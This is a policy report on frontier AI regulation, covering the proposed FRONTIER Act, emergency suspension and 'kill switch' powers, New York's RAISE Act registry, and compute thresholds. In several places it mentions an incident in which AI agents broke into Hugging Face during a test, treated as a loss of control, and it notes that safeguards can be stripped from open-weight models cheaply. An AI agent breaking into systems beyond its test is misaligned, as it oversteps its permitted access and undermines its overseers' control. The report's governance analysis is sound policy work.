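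Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, and on open-ended ones. AI might therefore automate much of AI research without producing superintelligence. If they are right, institutions have some time to adapt, and reforming them is a better use of effort than relying entirely on controlling the models.

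In November 2026 US Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, one from each party, made a practical version of the argument when they urged the task force to protect infrastructure, banks and popular software from AI-enabled attacks. They wanted faster deployment of defensive AI and strong security standards for autonomous agents, according to LaCasse. Resilience may therefore need its own mandates, since a hospital or software company can be as reluctant as an AI developer to spend money on safety.

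The approach has two main weaknesses. First, some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, could kill many people before society recovered, and institutions may not have the time that the argument assumes if AI research accelerates sharply. Second, defenders need advance warning of threats. In December 2026 officials and the accord's signatories discussed AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography and judged that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies had told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses although no common international rule required it. That is a success for voluntary disclosure, but the next developer to find such a weakness may be less forthcoming.

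Someone who puts resilience first can still support a reporting duty. Bommasani, who co-wrote the case for resilience, was also a lead writer of the California study that recommended disclosure.

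## The case that the minimum is too little

Suppose a company finds that its new model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. It registers the model, publishes the test result and releases it anyway. If registration and disclosure are its only duties, the company has broken no rule. A tripwire would change the outcome only if it required the company to hold the model back, and a company that writes its own tripwires can choose a milder response. Critics of the minimum conclude that someone outside the company needs the power to stop the release.

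A coalition of American advocacy groups, from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, made this argument to the Senate in September 2026. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they welcomed the companies' voluntary transparency but wrote that it would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set those standards and independent auditors to check every advanced model before a company used it, even internally.

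Critics also worry that a weak rule gives false confidence. A hospital choosing software may treat a listing on a government register as a sign of safety, and legislators who created the register may feel they have dealt with the problem. But a company with a good record of disclosure can still have a serious failure. OpenAI ranked first when Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on their 2023 promises, and a year later its agents broke into Hugging Face. One company's case proves little about the others, but its score would not have warned a buyer of the failure.

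### Outside verifiers

The stronger proposals before the US Congress differ mainly in how much power they give the state. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, includes a register, public safety frameworks and incident reports. It adds private verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department. A frontier developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

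The verifier would see the company's unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would be adequate if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, weighing both by size and probability. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. This test could allow a lot of risk. If a model was expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $10 billion and its safeguards could pass. Someone who thinks no company should take a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster would want a different test.

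A company that gets a bad report has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill does not explicitly require the company to carry out the recommendations, and a bad report does not by itself block a release. Trahan's November 2026 revisions would address this weakness by adding orders to correct a fault, but Congress has not adopted the revisions.

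Outside verification also requires verifiers, and ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the checking at first because no market of independent private firms exists yet. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a verifier begins up to a year after the department licenses the first verifier that has room for a client. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 July 2027, the department would have until late December to write the licensing rules, so a developer might not need a verifier until the end of 2028.

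### Emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on that model's outputs, unless it provided otherwise. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. It could also challenge a final order in court.

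The government can enforce this tripwire, but its threshold is very high. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in as a loss of control within 72 hours. To suspend the model, though, the Secretary would have needed grounds to expect a far more harmful incident. The bill also limits the government's power by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

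Two other proposals would create similar powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same week, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could then order companies to take emergency action (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is still only an outline, published by three House members on 19 November. It includes a "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger, alongside safety frameworks and incident reporting (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

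An emergency power is useful only if officials can recognise the emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks what evidence would justify a shutdown under the November proposals, who could act on it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. If the trigger is vague, a cautious official could wait too long and an aggressive one could stop a model without good reason.

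### Blocking a release

An emergency order stops a company from doing something it was already free to do, whereas a power over release can make the company wait before it acts. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill with such a power in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of the terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

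An earlier Senate bill made testing a condition of release. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that developers would have to give information to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and could not deploy a model until they had complied with the programme's requirements. This is weaker than requiring government approval of a safety case, because a developer can comply with a test without passing it.

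The bill could still have led to licensing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* points out that the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, and that licensing was among the options. A 2024 U.S. Senate bill had already proposed a dedicated regulator, an AI Safety Review Office, to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power.

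### A ban

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building it.

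The main difficulty is defining superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligent if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. By December 2026, a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale qualified, because a broad range need not include every task. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It fits the sponsors' fear better, but it is much harder to test for safely.

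The proposals also carry very different penalties. The figure for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes from ObjectSecurity, a security company.

| Proposal | When the power applies | Who holds it | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: verifiers | The developer passes the revenue and spending thresholds | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Introduced in July 2026, not law |
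| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations | Introduced in July 2026, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Federal government | Civil penalties | Outline published in November 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The developer wants to deploy an advanced model | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day | Proposed in September 2025, not law |
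| Senate draft | The government judges a model unsafe | Federal government, subject to court challenge | Blocked release | Under negotiation in September 2026, not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system meets the definition, or a developer breaks the pause | New cabinet-level agency | The "corporate death penalty" for companies and up to 20 years in prison for people | Announced in September 2026, not law |

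None of the bills is close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee session on it in September and wanted to add rules on containing models. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

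### Floor or ceiling

The most heated dispute over the FRONTIER Act has been about *preemption*, the power of federal law to override state law. If federal law gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, a state could still require a report within 24 hours if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

Obernolte and Trahan first sought a single national standard in their June 2026 draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden for three years state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), ARI's president, Brad Carson, complained that the draft turned the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but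 judged it net-negative as written because it overrode so much state law.

The sponsors narrowed the override of state law in July. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits, as examples of the laws the clause targets. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI welcomed the narrower override. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the override and to the bill's lack of a way for whistleblowers to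 report violations.

The new clause also dropped the three-year limit, so within its three areas states would have to wait for Congress to act again, however much the technology had changed. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could release developers from the rules by raising the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but it could not lower them. Only Congress could extend the rules to a dangerous model that needed less compute.

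Trahan's November revisions make the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed. The SAFE AI Act outline takes the same approach, and its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. But the Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws, so the two chambers may still disagree.

The effect of an international minimum depends on what it lets states add as well as on what it requires. The Venice proposal is formally a minimum, but its call for states to recognise one another's safety frameworks could limit how strict states can be in practice. If a strict country had to admit any model that met a lax country's rules, its stricter rules would bind mainly its own companies. To avoid this, the minimum would need to let each state apply its extra requirements to imported models.

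### Whether a minimum can grow

Supporters of the minimum reply that every stronger power depends on it. To issue an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must name the developer and the model, describe the danger and give reasons. Without a register and incident reports, the Secretary might not know enough to do so. Hawley and Blumenthal reasoned similarly, and under the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the testing programme is meant to give Congress the data it needs for later oversight.

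This is a good reason to build the register first, and few critics would disagree. But legislators may never add the stronger powers, or may add them too late.

International banking rules give some evidence on both points. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and banking supervisors, agreed on a common minimum for internationally active banks and left countries free to require more. Banks had to hold capital, which absorbs losses, equal to at least 8% of their assets weighted by risk. In practice only 2% had to be common equity, the most reliable kind. Many banks that met the rules still failed or needed rescuing in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In 2010 the committee raised the common equity minimum to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%, to take full effect in 2019.

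Countries therefore did strengthen a common minimum, and they could build on definitions and supervisors they already had. But they did so 22 years after the first agreement, and only because of a disaster. That pattern will alarm people who fear that the first AI catastrophe could be irreversible.

California has moved faster. In September 2025 it enacted SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. In November 2026, as the Bureau of AI describes, the state published recommendations for government-set baseline safety standards. These are not yet law, but California reached this point in 14 months without a catastrophe to prompt it. It could do so because Congress had not limited what states may require.

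## What a register would record

A register of frontier AI could record companies, their models, or both. Companies that make medical devices for the American market file both kinds of record with the Food and Drug Administration, one identifying the company and its premises and the other listing its products. The Venice signatories asked for "model registration", which would record models. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a record of companies.

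Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly made an early call for national registers of models in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), objecting that governments knew only what the companies chose to tell them. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, worked out the fullest design in *AI Model Registries* (2024).

Governments have tried several versions of a register. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model with what it calls *systemic risk*, meaning the model is capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act also sets up a database for high-risk uses of AI, such as in education and policing. *AI Model Registries*,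 a 2024 review of existing rules by Convergence Analysis, describes that database as mainly a contact directory. China requires companies to file certain algorithms, and now generative AI services, with its internet regulator.

| Scheme | Who files | When | Who can see the entry | Penalty for not filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Developers of large generative models | Before deployment | Government, which may share some of it | Nobody may deploy or use the model |
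| McKernon and colleagues | Developers of frontier models | Before public release | Government, though anyone can check whether a model is registered | Fines, and business customers may not use the model |
| US order of 2023 (rescinded) | Developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters | From the planning stage onwards | Federal government | No longer applies |
| EU notification | Developers of models with systemic risk | Within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that they will | Commission, which must publish a list of the models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
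| China's filing | Providers of public services that could sway opinion | In practice, before launch for generative AI | Regulator, which publishes a list of services | Suspension of the service |
| New York | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | State office, which must publish a list of companies | $1,000 a day |

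### When to file

An early filing gives officials time to prepare, but the information in it is less reliable. A developer cannot report test results for a model it has not finished and may never release. Other industries register early anyway. In the United States, companies must register new drugs before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacture, and regulators review nuclear plants from the design phase.

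McKernon and colleagues chose the moment before public release, mainly because it is cheaper for everyone and because release exposes the model to many more people who might misuse it. They acknowledged that a model could do harm earlier, for example if someone stole its weights or it escaped control during testing. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began inside a test, so the risk of earlier harm now looks more important than it did in 2024.

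The American order would have given the government much earlier warning, because developers had to report training that they were doing or planning. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover the next six months, but it had not finalized the proposal when Trump rescinded the order. The EU's notification can also come before training ends, since a company usually knows months ahead how much compute it will use.

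China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms let a company file up to ten days after launch. Its 2023 rules for generative AI also require a security assessment, which in practice officials review before a service opens to the public, and they can withhold approval. That makes the Chinese filing system closer to a licence than to a register. Convergence Analysis judges that the system's main purpose is to align algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social aims. The 2023 rules do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so a dangerous model kept inside a laboratory could go unrecorded. China therefore has the offices and filing practice that a common minimum standard would need, but its entries would have to cover different facts.

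### The facts in an entry

Hadfield and colleagues wanted each entry to give the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The weights and the data themselves would stay with the company. McKernon and colleagues expanded the list to eleven groups of facts. They still called it minimal, because developers would already have most of the information.

Several facts describe the model's scale. The developer reports how many *parameters* (adjustable numbers) the model has and how many are active on average when it runs, because some models use only a small part of them at a time. It reports the training compute, including any later retraining, to within 10% of what an independent assessor would find. It also reports the amount of training data, to within 5%, and selects the types of data from a list that includes text, video and biological data.

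To help officials in an emergency, the register would also record whether outsiders can download the weights, which cloud company runs the model and how the developer guards against theft.

McKernon and colleagues left out facts that would help a thief or saboteur, such as the location of data centres. They also left out the source and copyright status of the training data, at least at first, because they expected developers to strongly resist disclosing this information.

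The most useful part of the entry is the developer's test results. A weakness of the design is that the developer must share the results of any evaluations it has run but does not have to run any. A company that never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have no result to report, while a more careful company might have to report an alarming score and could look worse as a result. McKernon and colleagues made testing optional because they thought the available tests were too immature to require of everyone, and they wanted to add required tests once better ones existed.

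The developer would also list the safety indicators it monitors after release, the level of each that triggers a response, and what that response is. These are effectively tripwires, so officials could use the register to compare companies' tripwires even if the law did not prescribe any.

The official schemes require less information, or different information. Under the American order, companies had to report their physical and digital security, who owned and possessed the weights, and the results of red-teaming. An EU notification must include the information needed to show that the model has reached the threshold. The Commission's AI Office can then request technical documents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters. This keeps the first filing short, but officials get the details only if they request them.

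### Secrecy and updates

A detailed entry could help a competitor copy a design, or show a criminal which model is best at hacking. Both American proposals would therefore keep most of the register confidential. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted this with the draft of the EU's AI Act at the time, which would have put details of models in a public database. But confidentiality depends on the government's own security, so collecting less information would reduce what hackers could steal. In 2015, hackers took 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management.

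McKernon and colleagues would give the public limited access to the register. Anyone could look up a model and see whether its developer had registered it, so a bank could check the model behind its customer service before signing a contract.

Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought that quarterly updates would burden companies without revealing much more, and that a yearly update would be out of date before the next one arrived.

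Developers also release many variants of the same model, and a full entry for each would make the important ones hard to find. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, was originally a family of eight models, and by 2024 the name covered at least fifty. Under the 2024 design, a developer could register a family and describe only its most capable members in full. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous maximum for size, compute or data by 20%. If the largest model in a family took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a version trained with 3.9 × 10^26 would need a full entry, while one trained with 3.3 × 10^26 would only need to be listed by name.

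The rule could miss a model that became much more capable through better methods, with no increase in size, compute or data. McKernon and colleagues tried to cover this by also requiring a full entry when a dangerous capability rose sharply, although they admitted that reliable tests for this did not exist. As a backstop, any model released more than two years after its family's first registration would have to start a new family, but two years is a long time in this field.

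A company might also put all its models in one family to save paperwork. To discourage this, every member of a family would have to meet the strictest requirements that applied to any of them.

### Developers who do not file

Hadfield and colleagues expected most companies that complied to be harmless. They saw this as an advantage, because a developer that avoided such a simple duty would stand out and deserve a closer look. But a company that never files does not appear in the register, so officials would need another source to find it, such as a cloud provider, a customer or an employee.

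Customers are the main enforcers in both proposals. Hadfield and colleagues would make it illegal to use or deploy an unregistered model, so buyers would ask for proof of registration. McKernon and colleagues compared this to a pharmacy, which has to check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. Relying on customers works well for companies that sell to businesses, but it does little about developers that use their models only internally or give the weights away to people willing to break the rule.

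Hadfield and colleagues also wanted authorities to be able to strike a model off the register if the developer's disclosures were inadequate or deceptive. Nobody could then legally use the model, so authorities would in effect be able to withdraw it from sale. Hadfield and colleagues did not propose a safety standard for models, and McKernon and colleagues said expressly that a register should not include licensing. Still, the power to de-register is a fair reason to fear that a register could turn into a licence. A legislature could address this by letting officials strike off a model for a false or missing filing, but leaving the decision to remove a model for being dangerous to a separate law.

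### New York's section 1428

New York's rules are part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives the text of section 1428, which creates the register. This report counts the "disclosure statement" required by the section as registration because its main effect is to let the state know that a developer exists.

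A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even partly, unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. The statement must contain:

- the company's identity and every name it does business under;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its large owners;
- the names and contact details of three people, the first of whom must answer the government's questions about the Act.

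Which owners a developer must disclose depends on whether its shares are publicly traded. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or has done so in the past five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the statement must list only owners of 50% or more. An investor with 30% would therefore appear in a private company's statement but not in a public company's, and many public companies would have nobody to list. When a developer goes public, its statement could stop listing most of its large shareholders, though they may appear in filings with financial regulators.

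The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the reported information changes materially or the frontier model changes owners. Two years would be far too long for test results but is more reasonable for names and addresses, particularly as a material change requires earlier renewal.

Large developers also pay the costs of administering the whole Act in "pro rata shares", but the section does not specify how to calculate those shares. If the office cost a hypothetical $6 million a year and six companies split it equally, each would pay $1 million. If they split it by revenue, companies with higher revenue would pay more.

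The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. The section does not require it to name their owners.

A company that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. It also owes an amount equal to any unpaid share of the costs, so it cannot save money by staying off the register. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, or about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company covered by the section. McKernon and colleagues preferred fines based on turnover. One of their precedents was the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, or $20 million for the same company.

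The penalty specific to the register is $1,000 a day. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) links the duty to register with much larger fines, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those fines are in a different section of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which lets the attorney general seek them in court when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document", makes certain false statements, does not report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework.

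The larger fines might still apply in some cases. The attorney general could argue that an unfiled statement is a document the company failed to transmit, and the daily penalty is "in addition to any other penalty" under the Act. But the legislature would have had little reason to set a small penalty for not registering if it meant the large one to apply every time. No court has decided this because the Act is not yet in force.

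New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January to register. Chip Dispatch reports that a spokesperson declined to give details of how the state would act against companies that did not. The register belongs to DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the office got its first full-time employee in September. On 17 November, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

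An office this new can probably keep a list of companies and telephone numbers, but a register of models would need staff who could tell whether a reported test result was plausible. McKernon and colleagues saw this need for expertise as a reason for governments to run registers themselves instead of hiring contractors, because officials would learn by doing the work.

### One company in two registers

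In this invented example, a private company called Larkfield AI plans to release a model, Heron 3, in March 2027. It is also testing a more capable successor, Heron 4, internally.

| | New York's statement | Entry in McKernon and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Larkfield AI, Inc., also trading as Heron Labs | The same, with its legal form and business registration number |
| Addresses | Head office in San Francisco, branch in Manhattan | Head office in San Francisco |
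| Owners | A founder with 22%, two funds with 18% and 9%, and a third fund that sold its 6% in 2024 | Optional |
| Contacts | Three named people | Telephone, email and an emergency contact |
| Model | Not required | Heron 3, for release on 1 March 2027, with weights kept private |
| Scale | Not required | 2 trillion parameters, of which 150 billion are active; 3 × 10^26 FLOP; 40 trillion tokens (pieces of data) of text, images and biological data |
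| Hardware | Not required | A cluster able to perform 5 × 10^19 operations a second, and the name of the cloud company that runs the model |
| Security | Not required | Two employees must approve any copying of the weights |
| Test results | Not required | Heron 3 broke into 14 of 20 practice computer networks |
| Monitoring | Not required | If more than 50 users a week try to plan cyberattacks, Larkfield restricts the model's hacking abilities and informs the government |
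| Next update | Within two years, or on a material change | Within six months |

Suppose that in April someone uses Heron 3 to attack a group of hospitals. An official who has only the New York statement knows whom to call and who owns the company, but has to ask for everything else. An official who has the model register already knows that Heron 3 is good at breaking into networks, that Larkfield can still cut off access because it kept the weights, and which cloud company could help if Larkfield didn't answer. The official might also have noticed the test result in March and asked about safeguards before the attack.

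Under a separate section of New York's Act, Larkfield must publish a report, including a summary of its risk assessments, whenever it releases a new frontier model. An official could read the Heron 3 report on Larkfield's website. But each company uses its own format, and there is no central list of models that would show whether a report is missing.

If the attack came from Heron 4, neither entry would mention the model. Larkfield hasn't released it, so the 2024 design would not yet require an entry, and New York's statement does not list models. Larkfield would have to send New York regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these are confidential and fall under a separate section. The rescinded American order would have revealed Heron 4 during training, as would the registration of training runs that IDAIS recommended in Beijing.

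New York could fill much of this gap without new legislation. Section 1428 lets the office decide what else a statement must contain, and section 1429 lets it consider further reporting duties. If the office required each statement to include one line on every frontier model the company was training, using internally or selling, the state would have a basic register of models as well as companies. Larkfield would then have to declare Heron 4 long before anyone outside the company could use it.

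## Which models and developers the rules would catch

A register needs a rule for which developers must file. The EU, California and New York all rely mainly on training compute. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, while the two states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In both states, developers with annual revenue above $500 million have more duties.

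### Why laws count compute

Compute is an indirect measure of danger. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but uses it because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number.

Developers also know a model's training compute early, because they have to reserve chips before a large training run. They cannot test the model until it exists or count its users until it is released. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law cannot easily impose duties about training data on a developer that learns only after release that it is covered.

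Outsiders can partly check how much computing power a developer used, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long. Such checks are useful because companies that judge for themselves whether a law covers them may decide that it doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that left this judgement to companies and produced little visible compliance.

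### A worked example

A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token. Its training compute, C, is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the model.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters (5 × 10^11) on 30 trillion tokens (3 × 10^13). The training compute is then 9 × 10^25 operations, which is nine times the EU threshold but 10% below the threshold in California and New York. A cloud company could check this figure from the hardware. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at half that speed on average, 50,000 chips would take about 42 days.

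The developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards better attempts. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26. California and New York both count this later training, so the model becomes a frontier model. If the developer planned the extra training from the start, it was a "frontier developer" as soon as training began, because both laws include compute that a developer intends to use.

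Developers can still dispute cases close to a threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a company could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that actually took slightly more than 10^25 to train.

The laws also differ in what they count. The table compares the Commission's guidelines with SB 53, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the RAISE Act, as given in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. *Synthetic data* is training data that a model has generated.

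| Computation | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later training by the same developer | Counts | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Counts, even for data the developer discards | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model that the new model learns from | Does not count | Not mentioned |
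| Safety tests and red-teaming | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Two countries could therefore adopt the same threshold but cover different models. A common minimum standard would need a shared counting rule as well as a shared threshold.

### Small models with large abilities

*Distillation* trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose the model in the example is the teacher for a student with 50 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold, yet the student may perform almost as well as its teacher on many tasks.

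The EU's rule on synthetic data catches some of these student models. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so if the teacher generated all 10 trillion tokens, that took about 10^25 FLOP. The student's total would then be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. If the teacher generated only a tenth of the tokens, the total would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. Both totals are far below the American threshold.

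The Commission also treats a company's later development of a model as part of the same model, so if a company distils its own covered model, the distilled model may be covered too. This does not apply when one company distils another's model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, suggests that California may need to count the original model's training compute towards the distilled model's total, but accepts that officials would struggle to trace it. New York's legislators considered a rule for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, then dropped it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, suggests that they realised other techniques could also produce small, powerful models.

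Better training methods have a similar effect. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited scope but warns that training efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in about four and a half years.

A model can also do better without further training if its user pays for more computation on each problem, for example to reason for longer or to try a hundred answers and choose the best. None of the three laws counts this computation towards the model's total. Bommasani and colleagues give the shift towards computation at the time of use as one reason not to rely on training compute alone.

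### Models that stay inside the company

California's and New York's laws cover a frontier model from the start of training, whether or not the developer releases it. But the developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes the model available to a third party, and only large developers must send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use.

A company's duties under EU law depend on whether it has placed a model on the European market. Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the law exempts models they keep in-house.

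A model used only to help design its successor is a harder case. The company could argue that no customer depends on the model, and the Commission could reply that the company's next product depends on it. Such a model might be the most capable one the company has, so a common minimum standard should explicitly cover internal use.

### Open-weight models that others change

In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the result as its legal provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, which had used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total after reinforcement learning, that limit would be about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

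This spares the many businesses that make small adjustments, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the limit. But removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that compute. The one-third rule is only an indication of whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore try to hold someone responsible for a dangerous change that used little compute, though doing so for every copy would be difficult. The original developer has duties too, because the EU's open-source exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

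California's law is less clear. Curl thinks it probably counts the original developer's compute as well as the compute used for fine-tuning. Airbnb uses Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so on this reading it might become a frontier developer by adapting a large enough version for customer service. Airbnb might not know it had done so, because Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute. If the original compute doesn't count, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could adapt a powerful open model and avoid the law.

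Airbnb would have a good argument against the broad reading, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and Airbnb would have used very little. Curl proposes counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. That seems sensible, though someone would have to define "substantial".

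### Developers below the revenue line

Under the two state laws, a company that trains a frontier model must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, even if its revenue is $500 million or less. These smaller companies don't have to publish a safety framework or summarise their risk assessments, and New York doesn't require them to register. Commentators, including CSIS, sometimes wrongly describe the laws as applying only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

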